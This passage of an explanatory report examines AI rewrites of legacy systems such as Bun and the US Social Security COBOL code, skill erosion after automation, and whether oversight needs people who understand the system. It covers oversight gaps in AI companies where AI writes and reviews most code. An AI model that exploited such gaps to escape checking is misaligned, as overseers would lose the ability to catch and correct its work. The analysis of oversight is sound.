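The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays pensions and disability benefits to nearly 70 million people a month. In 2016 its inspector general counted more than 60 million lines of COBOL in the agency's systems, plus millions more in other old languages. The SSA has not substantially updated its core systems since the 1980s, when it built its own database software, according to *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months*, a Wired article reprinted by Reader Supported News.

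SSA's *IT Modernization Plan* (2017) had already set out a five-year programme, a large part of which was moving from COBOL to a newer language such as Java. Federal News Network reported that the work included about 128 supporting applications, most of them in COBOL. The agency last updated its modernisation plan in 2024.

In March 2025 Wired reported that DOGE wanted to move the whole system off COBOL within months. A month later, Insurance Journal (2025) quoted an unnamed source who said the agency would use AI to help with the upgrade and expected it to take three years and cost about $1 billion. Neither timetable came with a published plan.

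Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden, wrote to the head of the agency that June (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). They pointed out that DOGE had announced 7,000 job cuts at the agency and was also cutting the office that runs its computers. They accused the government of "firing the most knowledgeable workers" just as it needed them. They asked what share of the people working on the upgrade had any COBOL experience, how many technical staff had left, and how long the fired employees had worked there. The senators were political opponents of the project, but these are the right questions to ask about any rewrite.

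Newcomers can misread an old system when they have no help. Elon Musk and his staff claimed that tens of millions of people over 100 were receiving benefits. The records belonged to people for whom the agency had no date of death, which did not mean that anyone was being paid. The data was accurate enough for the agency staff who used it every day, because they knew what a missing date meant. An AI agent with only the code and the data might have made the same mistake, or it might have noticed that the payment program skips these records.

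The table compares the two projects.

| | Bun | Social Security |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | 535,496 lines of Zig | Over 60 million lines of COBOL |
| Age of the design | About five years | Dates largely from the 1980s |
| Who knew it | Its creator directed the rewrite | Staff, during large job cuts |
| Cost | About $165,000 in AI use | About $1 billion in all, reportedly |
| After a bad release | Users can keep the old version | People may miss payments they live on |

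At Bun's rate of 31 cents a line, the AI work on 60 million lines would cost about $18.5 million, which is less than 2% of the reported budget. This is a crude comparison between different languages and very different programs, but it suggests that most of the money would go on finding out what the system should do, testing it and keeping payments going in the meantime, rather than on translating the code.

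Errors would also matter more. If faults slipped through as often as they did at Bun, a system of this size would have about 2,100. The senators calculated that a problem with 0.1% of payments would affect almost 70,000 people.

The agency has one advantage over the payroll office. Congress sets the main benefit rules by law, so the reasons for them are at least partly on the public record. Somebody would still have to match each piece of COBOL to the law it implements, and find the pieces that implement a law Congress has since changed.

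The few months that Wired reported for the conversion have long passed, and by early December 2026 the agency did not seem to have announced that it was finished. Hager's ProPublica investigation, *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (2025), reported that DOGE had ignored upgrades the agency urgently needed, and that members of DOGE's team had taken the top technology jobs there. Since then, the agency has publicised improvements to its online services. Its website for claimants used to close for 29 hours of maintenance a week and now stays open, according to GovCIO's *Inside SSA’s Digital First Strategy to Modernize Services*. SSA also promises a "digital-first approach" in its *FY27 President's Budget Overview* (2026). An agency can do much of this work without replacing the underlying COBOL.

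GAO has also criticised the agency for not properly reviewing what it spends on running its existing systems, and warned that the agency may not know whether those systems still meet its needs. That would be a poor starting point for any rewrite, with or without AI, because the agency would first have to decide which parts of the old system were worth reproducing.

### Who understands the new code?

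Sumner says the Rust code "feels very similar" to the Zig for him and his team, and that anyone who understood the old code will understand the new. This is plausible for people who worked on Bun before the rewrite, because the files and functions mostly correspond. A developer who knew where Bun handled a network connection can probably still find it.

But no one tested whether Bun's developers could trace a fault or explain a design decision as well after the rewrite as before it. Alves and colleagues' study of the shopping-mall system didn't test people's understanding either. No bank or government seems to have published an account of a finished AI rewrite nearly as detailed as Sumner's, let alone one that measured what its staff knew before and after.

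Bun's developers also use Claude for repairs, so the team's quick repair of the 19 faults may show only that Claude found the problems. In an ordinary project, a quick repair is indirect evidence that the team understands the code, because somebody has to understand a fault to fix it. An organisation that relies on AI for maintenance loses this sign that its own people still know how the system works.

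The new code will also resemble the old code less over time, since Sumner plans to rework the translation gradually into more natural Rust. Piirainen counted the changes to Bun's code in the month before the August release and found 15,800 from the project's AI account and 790 from Sumner. A single change can be large or trivial, so these counts are weak evidence of who did the important thinking. But Sumner has said that "most of Bun's PRs come from Claude prompting Claude" (PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes). Developers who don't make the changes will have to read a great deal to keep up with them.

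The Zig project, by contrast, has banned all AI-written contributions. Loris Cro, who looks after its community, explains why in an essay that Willison quotes. Successful projects receive more patches than they can process, but the Zig team still helps newcomers get imperfect patches accepted, because a newcomer may become a trusted and prolific contributor. Willison sums up the argument by saying that reviewing a patch written by a language model does nothing to develop such contributors, even if the patch is perfect.

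## Does working with automation erode the skills of those who remain?

Bun's developers now leave most changes to Claude. The closest evidence of how this may affect their skills comes from studies of accountants, programmers learning an unfamiliar tool, and doctors who look for growths in the bowel.

People use the word "deskilling" for two different things. *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (Braverman, 1974) describes managers deliberately shifting work to less skilled people to cut costs and gain control. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) uses "skill erosion" for an unintended loss, in which people stop doing a task and gradually forget how. Canada's pay centre at Miramichi was closer to Braverman's kind, because the government saved money by replacing experienced advisers with a smaller and less experienced staff. Managers who replace staff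 can at least see who has gone, but skill erosion is much easier to miss because the people affected keep their titles and responsibilities.

### What automation leaves for people to do

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument about skill erosion in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the operators of industrial plants. Designers often consider the operator unreliable, so they automate as much of the job as they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

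To take over from an automated system, operators must be able to control the process by hand and diagnose what has gone wrong. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a plant to a new level of output smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a beginner again. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual is happening, which is when a beginner is least likely to cope.

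The same could happen to the programmers in the payroll office with the unexplained overtime rule. Suppose their program needs 50 repairs a year and an AI agent completes 48 of them. The programmers have to make the two repairs the agent couldn't, without the practice they would have gained from the other 48.

This is persuasive, but the studies Bainbridge cites here compared experts with beginners and did not follow experts as they lost their skill. They were also about controlling physical processes, and people may forget how to find faults in a program at a quite different rate.

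### Accountants who forgot depreciation

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found a case of skill erosion by accident. In November 2016, they were interviewing staff at a Finnish accounting firm about automation in general when three experienced accountants said they were struggling with a task that software used to do for them. The researchers kept returning until September 2020 and held 25 interviews with 16 people, including managers at the firm and at the company that made the software, which they call FAMSyst.

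The task was tracking clients' fixed assets, meaning the machines, vehicles and buildings they use for years. A company spreads the cost of each asset over its working life, which accountants call depreciation, but it may do this differently in its accounts and in its tax return. If a client writes off €10,000 of a machine in its accounts this year and €15,000 in its tax return, the accountant has to record the €5,000 difference and carry it forward, and do the same for every other asset. If someone forgets, the mismatch can grow for years and become very hard to trace.

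The accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method into FAMSyst, and the software did nearly everything else. It calculated the figures, filled in the tax forms and drafted answers to likely questions from the tax office. Its maker updated it whenever the law changed. The accountants rarely opened the help function that explained its calculations. One of them, the "key user", attended outside training and passed on what had changed. Another recalled not paying attention in the internal sessions because the software would take care of everything. The accountants sent the software's reports to the tax office without checking them, although they were legally responsible for their contents.

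The accountants were losing the skill, but neither they nor their managers noticed. The reports had fewer errors than before, so the tax office, which had often queried them, rarely did so now. The accountants had more time for other work, and the firm got more done with the same staff. "All was well as long as we had FAMSyst in use," the team leader said later.

This went on for seven years, or about ten according to Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues' first paper on the case, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018). In 2015, senior managers replaced both FAMSyst and the main accounting system with a single new one that had no special functions for fixed assets. The accountants asked for some to be added, but they could not list everything they needed because they did not know everything FAMSyst did. The people setting up the new system left out a function they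 called a "luxury feature", which turned out to record the differences between the two sets of depreciation figures.

Months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets did not match, and the accountants discovered that nobody had been recording the differences. The key user had left soon after the decision to drop FAMSyst. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's maker to trace the missing entries. The head of the unit, who knew the subject well, was surprised that her accountants could not say where the numbers in a tax report came from.

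Phoenix also went live without functions that people needed, but hundreds of Canadian pay advisers could have named them. At the accounting firm, nobody who was asked could name the missing function. A faithful AI rewrite of FAMSyst would have kept that function because it was in the code, but the accountants still would not have known it existed.

### Getting the skill back

The accountants relearned the task mostly by doing it. They could still open old cases in FAMSyst, and they copied its forms into spreadsheets to work out how it had arrived at its figures. They studied the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments and wrote manuals for one another. The managers ran workshops and made outside training compulsory, which they had previously only encouraged. By the middle of 2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. One accountant, who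 had mostly done ordinary accounting before, now spent most of her time on fixed assets, which she disliked.

Frimpong (2026) uses this case in *AI Debris* to argue that withdrawing an AI system does not restore the human abilities it displaced, although organisations often assume it will. Frimpong has no new data, but the accounting case supports the claim. It also shows that people can recover a skill if they have something to recover it from. The firm had the old software's records, a supplier who still understood the task and a few people who had learned it by hand. An organisation that deletes its old payroll program and lets the last expert retire would have none of these.

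One accountant could not recover the skill of doing the harder calculations herself because she had never learned it, having joined the work at about the time the software arrived. Over a long enough period, never learning a skill probably matters more than forgetting it, because experts retire and their successors start with the automation in place.

### How the loss fed itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with four feedback loops, adapted from a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden". In this pattern, a quick fix relieves a problem but weakens people's ability to solve it properly, as someone who is always tired might drink more coffee instead of sleeping more. Balancing loops reduce the problem that started them, while reinforcing loops amplify the change that started them.

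| Loop | How it works | At the accounting firm |
|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness (balancing) | A task is a burden, so people work through it carefully; their skill slowly grows and the burden falls | After 2015, depreciation by hand became easier with practice |
| Reliance (balancing) | A task is a burden, so people leave it to automation, and the burden falls at once | FAMSyst produced the finished tax form |
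| Individual skill erosion (reinforcing) | Reliance makes people complacent; they pay less attention and lose skill; the task then seems harder, so they rely on automation more | Accountants stopped checking reports and following changes in the law |
| Organisational skill erosion (reinforcing) | Reliance improves results; managers become complacent and stop enforcing training; staff pay less attention and lose skill, so they rely on automation more | Managers left the expertise to one key user and never tested the others |

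In this model, careful work means knowing what the software is doing, keeping up with the rules and checking the results. The researchers suggest that managers look for lapses in these habits, since skill itself is hard to measure. Long before anyone made a serious mistake, a payroll manager could notice that nobody had questioned a report in a year.

The model also includes features of the software that encourage people to rely on it, such as its reliability and the explanations it provides. The accountants felt safe trusting FAMSyst partly because they could have looked up its reasoning if they had wanted to. The documentation that an AI agent writes during a rewrite could reassure staff in the same way, even if none of them read it.

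This evidence all comes from one firm and relies on what people remembered. Only four of the employees interviewed had experienced the erosion themselves, and nobody tested their skills. The researchers built the loops from the same interviews that the loops are supposed to explain. Other professional accountants who were shown the model found it understandable and relevant to their work, but this does not show that each step causes the next.

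Other studies of workplace software disagree about whether it erodes skill. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' 2018 paper cites a study by Sayed in which a company-wide planning system did not deskill employees, and one by Orellana in which staff lost knowledge of the task but gained knowledge of the software. The paper suggests that people may lose skill mainly when automation removes manual work without replacing it with mental work. The accountants presumably became skilled at using FAMSyst too, but that skill was of very little use once the software was gone.

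### Learning with an AI assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on how well people learn, rather than how much they forget. The participants were 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, which supported the research, describes them as mostly junior.

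Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that could still write complete, correct answers to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They had to find bugs, read code and explain concepts, all of which a person needs to do when checking AI-written code.

InfoQ (2026) reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15% of the marks, although they call it 17%. The effect size was 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.01). If scores in both groups were normally distributed, about 77% of the people without AI would score higher than the average person with it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Some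 people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one for people with AI, and had to fix them themselves. Fixing some of those errors required understanding how Trio works.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups according to how they had used the assistant.

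| What people did with the assistant | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then let it take over | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
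| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. Asking for explanations may have protected learning, but people chose how to use the assistant, and those who already understood more may have asked better questions. The groups are also tiny. The randomised part of the experiment shows only that giving people the assistant lowered their scores on average.

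The session took about an hour, so the experiment cannot show whether the gap would last. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to do more harm than a chat assistant because the user has even less to do. That seems likely for anyone who accepts an agent's work without question, but users can also ask an agent as many questions about a program as they like.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, and checks which of them reached two international competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results fit the idea that the competitions admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it instead of practising. On Codeforces, where nobody enforces a ban, both kinds of user can submit equally good work. A manager who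 sees only a team's finished code would also struggle to tell them apart.

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and employment, describes a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub around the time Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023. Less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code without ChatGPT, and experienced ones were only slightly slower on routine tasks. The programmers could still work without it, but it had been available for only a few months and was far less capable than today's tools.

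*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey in which 331 developers at Microsoft described what AI had let them do. Many had taken on work that used to be beyond them, and some said they were learning new skills. They were also writing down knowledge they had previously kept in their heads so that AI could use it, and these notes could help colleagues too.

But people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) recounts a 2025 experiment by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% is out of date, but the misjudgement is still a reason to be cautious about surveys. The Finnish accountants would also have reported no problem until they lost their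 software.

### Doctors working without AI again

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, measured how skilled doctors performed without AI after they had become used to working with it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

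Late in 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI software that marks suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the software was used, so researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

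Before the clinics had AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In roughly the three months after AI was introduced, they found them in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

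Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which doctors were worse at finding breast cancer when they expected AI support. If the cause is attention rather than ability, doctors might recover quickly once they knew the software was not coming back.

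Other things changed at the clinics too. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record.

The examinations with AI are a further reason for doubt, because the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the original 28.4%. An earlier trial had found that this software raised detection by about a fifth, which would have lifted the original rate to about 34%. If the doctors had only got worse at working without AI, their results with it should have been better than this. Something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, had probably lowered both rates. Detection rates also fell most at the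 clinics where they had been highest, which could be partly because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

A study by Okumura and colleagues suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a medical journal commentary on that study, calls its results "a reassuring signal" about colonoscopy with AI. Budzyń and colleagues ask for randomised trials in which doctors switch between working with and without the software. Until someone runs them, it is reasonable to suspect that AI lowered the Polish doctors' unaided performance, but the true effect may well be smaller than 6 points.

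### How this applies to a rewrite

None of these studies follows a team through an AI rewrite. The accountants relied on FAMSyst for years, whereas Claude translated Bun in 11 days, too short a time for anyone to forget much. Any erosion of skills would more likely come afterwards, if agents also did the repairs and changes that used to keep the staff in practice.

Staff also have to learn the new version, as Lockheed's workers did. If they ask an agent to fix each early fault, they may learn very little about the program, like the people who had the assistant repair their Trio code.

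But staff who look after a legacy system may already get little practice, and a rewrite could give them more if they asked the agent how the old program worked and then tested its answers. Whether an organisation gains or loses skill therefore depends partly on how much practice its staff were getting before the rewrite, and none of these studies measured that for software staff.

### Which skills can an organisation let go?

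Some skills are not worth preserving. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite cursive handwriting and changing gears by hand, and point out that keeping up useless skills takes time away from learning useful ones. Most programmers stopped writing assembly language long ago because compilers produce machine instructions so reliably that hardly anyone needs to check them. AI now writes code so well that people could reasonably argue that much of programming is no longer worth practicing either.

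The comparison works for translating code, but less well for deciding what the code should do. The definition of a programming language determines whether a compiler's output is correct, but no similar standard determines whether group 7 should still get double time in December. The payroll office has to answer for that decision whether a person or an AI wrote the program.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues consider skill erosion harmful when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand well enough to step in. This suggests a test for whether a skill is obsolete. If the automation produced a wrong result or stopped working, would anyone in the organisation have to answer for it, and would they need this skill to put things right before serious harm was done? If the answer to either question is no, the organisation can let the skill go.

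| Skill in the payroll office | Does anyone need it after the rewrite? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Writing new COBOL | Not once the old program is out of use | Let it go |
| Correcting group codes by hand each December | Not if the new program updates them promptly | Let it go |
| Reading COBOL | Yes, while disputes about past pay may depend on the old code | Keep it for now |
| Working out a payslip from the labour agreement | Yes, because the office must be able to justify what it pays | Keep it |
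| Tracing a wrong payment through the new program | Yes, unless an outside specialist can do it before the next payday | Keep it or buy it in |

The accounting firm needed about two years to rebuild its skills, and it could keep operating during that time because consultants corrected its reports. Employees who depend on their wages cannot wait two years.

An organisation can also misjudge which skills its staff need because it does not know what its automation does. If someone had asked the Finnish accountants in 2014 whether they needed to know how to record depreciation differences, they might have said no, because they did not realise that anyone had to record them.

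A skill that is obsolete almost everywhere may still be essential to a few organisations. For example, the US Treasury still needs assembly language, even though most programmers never will.

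## Does oversight need people who understand the system?

Staff who can trace a wrong payment or explain an overtime rule cost money, and an organisation that has just paid for an AI rewrite may wonder whether it still needs them. The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. Overseeing a system means noticing when it is wrong, judging what would be right, and correcting or stopping it.
2. To do any of these, people need a standard that is independent of the system.
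3. For many old systems, part of that standard exists only in experts' memories and in rules that nobody wrote down.
4. Rewriting a system with AI can remove both.

If all four premises are true, an AI rewrite can leave an organisation unable to oversee its own system.

### Testing the argument on the payroll office

Suppose the office's new program has dropped the unexplained overtime exception for group 7. In January an employee in that group asks why ten hours of December overtime, at a basic rate of $20 an hour, earned her $300 instead of the $400 she got a year earlier. Somebody has to decide which figure is right and, if it is $400, get the program changed.

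Dividing oversight into noticing, judging and correcting is a definition, so evidence cannot refute it, but researchers who study oversight define it similarly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks. In this framework, people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that they should and have enough control to do it. The framework concerns AI systems in use, such as software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The new payroll program is ordinary code that an AI wrote, so the framework applies to it only by extension.

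People most clearly need an independent standard when they have to judge what is right. A clerk who checks the $300 against a report from the same program learns only that the program's outputs are consistent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the general point that keeping a human in the loop helps only "if the human can independently see into the loop". But noticing a possible error takes less. From last year's payslip alone, the employee could tell that something had changed, but not whether the change was a mistake. A manager can also halt a pay run on suspicion, although nobody gets paid while it is stopped. So the premise is too strong. People can notice some errors and stop a system without knowing what would be right, but they cannot correct it without that knowledge.

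Where the standard can be found depends on why the exception exists. If a court ordered it, a new clerk could in principle find the court's file. If a programmer added it to get round a fault in an old accounting system and left no note, only that programmer knows why. Contracts and laws set out the rules for basic pay and income tax. The premise therefore applies to only part of a system, and nobody seems to have measured how large that part usually is. It was large in Canada's old pay system, but may be much smaller at the US Social Security Administration, whose main benefit rules are in law.

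The premise that AI rewriting can remove this knowledge is easy to accept but weak, because it claims only that the loss is possible. The loss comes from what the organisation does around the translation, such as letting the last COBOL programmer go or deleting the old code, rather than from the translation itself. The Canadian government lost experienced advisers, and AI played no part. But AI now lets a team finish a rewrite without anyone having to learn why the old rules exist. Nobody can say how often this leads to a loss of knowledge without testing what staff know before and after a rewrite.

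So after the rewrite, the office could probably still notice that group 7's pay had changed, and it could still stop the program. It might be unable to work out what it owed those employees, but only under rules whose reasons it had lost.

### How much understanding is enough?

Probably nobody has ever understood every line of a large payroll system, so oversight cannot require that. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it does require a minimum level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. People above the threshold can check a plausible-looking output for errors, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to refer a case to someone else. Being good at one of these does not make up for being unable to do another. In the payroll office, this might mean finding the fault in a December payslip, working out without AI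 how the program reached $300, and realising that a lawyer should look at group 7 before the next pay run.

Lin and colleagues do not expect programmers to memorise syntax, but they see it as one sign that a programmer has fallen below the threshold when debugging turns into handing the problem back to the AI. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, a 2026 study of people who build software agents, found engineers doing this. One participant described giving a bug to an AI, asking for a fix and rerunning the tests. Some knew the risk ("I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code") and accepted it under pressure to deliver.

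Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight often collapses suddenly, because AI makes up for the gaps in people's understanding until something unusual happens. They offer no data of their own. The Finnish accountants who lost their depreciation software seem to be an example, but their skill may have faded slowly for years before they discovered the loss all at once. If so, managers could have caught the decline early by testing the accountants, whereas a sudden collapse would give managers little warning.

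Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, think in terms of a balance rather than a minimum. They write about companies that use AI to do AI research and development (R&D), and they define oversight as understanding this process and exercising informed control over it. Their central idea is the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

They do not give the gap a unit, but it can be measured as the number of program changes that need an expert's check and don't get one. Suppose 40 changes a month to the payroll program need a check and the staff check 30, which leaves a gap of 10. After the rewrite, agents make changes four times as fast, so 160 a month need checking. AI tools let the staff check 60 in the same time, twice as many as before, but the gap still grows to 100. If the agents also took over enough routine work for the staff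 to spend nearly three times as long on checking, the staff could keep up. The gap would also shrink if the agents made so few mistakes that fewer of their changes needed a check.

So automation can widen or narrow the gap. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who stop working directly on code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, and each check would then also catch fewer of them. They add that a company may have enough capable people and still decide not to spend their time on oversight. They propose ways to track all this but have not measured the gap anywhere.

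The threshold, the gap and the framework by Gaube and colleagues are all conceptual. Researchers have measured something much narrower. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short piece of Java by hand and another with an AI chat assistant. The researchers then planted errors in both, such as a reversed condition or a number that was off by one, and asked the participants, who had not known this test was coming, to find them. On average, participants found 11% more of the errors in code they had written themselves, and finished 20% faster.

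The programs were tiny and the assistant was a small open model, well behind the best current ones. The participants also had a written description of what each program should do, so the experiment measures how well people notice errors when they already have a standard to judge by. The payroll office has no such description of the overtime exception, and nobody there wrote the old program. The comparison matters most to organisations whose own staff would otherwise have done the rewrite.

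Oertel and colleagues also describe three smaller or related experiments with mixed results. Qiao and colleagues gave 15 developers an AI assistant for work on an existing code base. The developers performed better but understood the code no better, although those who often checked the assistant's work tended to understand more. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension among 21 participants. Balepur and colleagues found that students who had built a website with a coding agent did much worse than chatbot users on questions about the purpose of their own code. These experiments all tested individuals, whereas the software researcher Margaret Storey worries more about what a team understands together. In *Cognitive Debt Revisited* (2026), she uses "cognitive debt" for the gap between how a system has developed and the team's shared understanding of how and why it works.

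### What AI companies say about their own code

AI companies have gone further than almost anyone else in letting AI write the software they depend on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed figures, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects figures for Anthropic's rivals.

| Company | Share of code written by AI | What the figure counts |
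|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 80% in May 2026 | Lines merged into its production code that it can trace to Claude |
| OpenAI | 80% | An estimate that Greg Brockman, its president, gave in an interview |
| Google | 75% | New code that AI generated and engineers approved |

Anthropic's share was in the low single digits before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the real gain. At OpenAI, agents now produce more than three days of research output for each day a person works, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

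It is much harder to find out how much of this code people still read. Bodkin and colleagues looked at the measures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their own automation and found none that covers what staff understand. That leaves only personal accounts. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said staff had no real choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first had produced. Roon said people were still reading the code a generation or so of models earlier. These accounts come from only two people, and other teams may well be more careful.

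Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, accounted for 99.8% of OpenAI employees' output tokens (the units in which a model produces text). This figure measures which product employees use, but not whether they read what Codex writes.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they can merge. The company says human review has become a bottleneck. It also reports that staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often, and treats this as evidence that the code works. That may well be the reason, but staff would also make fewer corrections if they were looking less closely. The company's measure of Claude's success at tasks has a similar weakness, because another Claude judges the results. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up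 to anymore".

Bodkin and colleagues report that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's R&D work by August 2026. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises it and approves the result. They point out that a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a stage of AI adoption in which people state what they want and step in only for exceptions, and he says Anthropic is moving towards it. Stepping in only for exceptions works for faults that cause a crash or a failed test, but an unexplained change to overtime would not show up as an exception.

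Bodkin and colleagues also found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had gone up while human reviewers made fewer comments per line. This may mean that review has become less thorough, but comments per line would also fall if the code had become cleaner or more repetitive.

A bank should be careful about copying these companies. Many of the people who decided what Anthropic's software should do presumably still work there and can often say whether a result is what they wanted. The payroll office cannot ask whoever added the group 7 exception forty years ago.

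### Had the knowledge already gone?

Many organisations may have little knowledge left for a rewrite to destroy. Nobody in the payroll office can explain the exception now, and its last COBOL programmer will retire even if the office keeps the old code. An agent could read the whole program, list its rules in plain language and produce code that a newly hired Java programmer can follow. Many of Anthropic's staff think other engineers can now understand and build on Claude's code about as easily as code written by people. Chan and colleagues add that agents leave extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's.

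This is right for an organisation that has lost all knowledge of its system, and a rewrite is then a gain. But an organisation cannot easily tell whether it has lost all of it. The people who still have the knowledge may work outside the IT department, like Canada's pay advisers, or may have retired. A manager who assumes the knowledge is gone has no reason to look for them.

Clearer code makes it easier to see what a program does, but it doesn't explain why, and tidying the code can destroy clues to the reason. Suppose the old program stores the overtime exception in a field called ARB-82, which a programmer named after a 1982 arbitration ruling. An agent might rename the field "special overtime flag", which is easier to read but no longer points to the ruling. An organisation can avoid this particular loss by keeping the old source code, which costs almost nothing to store.

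How much harm a rewrite does therefore depends on how much people knew about the system beforehand. An organisation could roughly estimate this by asking staff, including those outside IT, to explain a few dozen of the system's rules chosen at random.

### Could an organisation check the results instead?

People successfully oversee many things they do not understand in detail. A finance director who cannot read the code of the company's banking software will still notice if money goes missing. The payroll office can compare its totals with the bank's every month, look into unusual changes in pay and let employees appeal. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so understanding matters only if it helps to do that. They also describe a kind of oversight in which people monitor combined results over days or weeks instead of single decisions.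 One software practitioner interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) no longer tries to understand every line of code, and asks only that people can diagnose a system when they need to, using logs and diagrams.

An office that lacks such checks should introduce them before it worries about anybody's theory of the program. But the checks often compare the system's results with each other rather than with what the results should be. Suppose 12 people in group 7 each lose $100 of December overtime. The program's total and the amount that leaves the bank both fall by $1,200, so they still match. On a monthly payroll of $4 million, that is a drop of 0.03%, far too small to look unusual.

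*Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), a paper on supervising coding agents, reports that developers in an earlier study by Dhanorkar and colleagues found generated code hard to review and often relied on test results. Those results show how a program behaves in the tested cases, but not necessarily how a change fits into the rest of the code.

An appeal would expose the error if one of the 12 complained, but nobody would appeal against an overpayment. Somebody also has to decide the appeal. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) describes a hypothetical public agency that sends an applicant a clear and formally correct decision, but nobody the applicant can reach can explain why the rule takes the form it does. An appeal panel that couldn't explain the rule either could confirm that the office had applied it, but not that it was the right rule.

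The panel would not need to read Java, though. A labour lawyer with the agreement could settle what group 7 should get, and a programmer who had never seen the agreement could then change the code. Oversight can work with knowledge divided this way, as long as the people with the different parts can find each other. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) makes the related point that a repository containing the answer is not enough for a group unless people can connect it with what they know.

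### Could an AI do the understanding?

Paying employees to understand a software system looks wasteful if an AI knows it better than any employee could. An AI agent can read an entire payroll system and answer questions about it at any hour, and it never retires. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past its engineers and caused incidents on its website, claude.ai.

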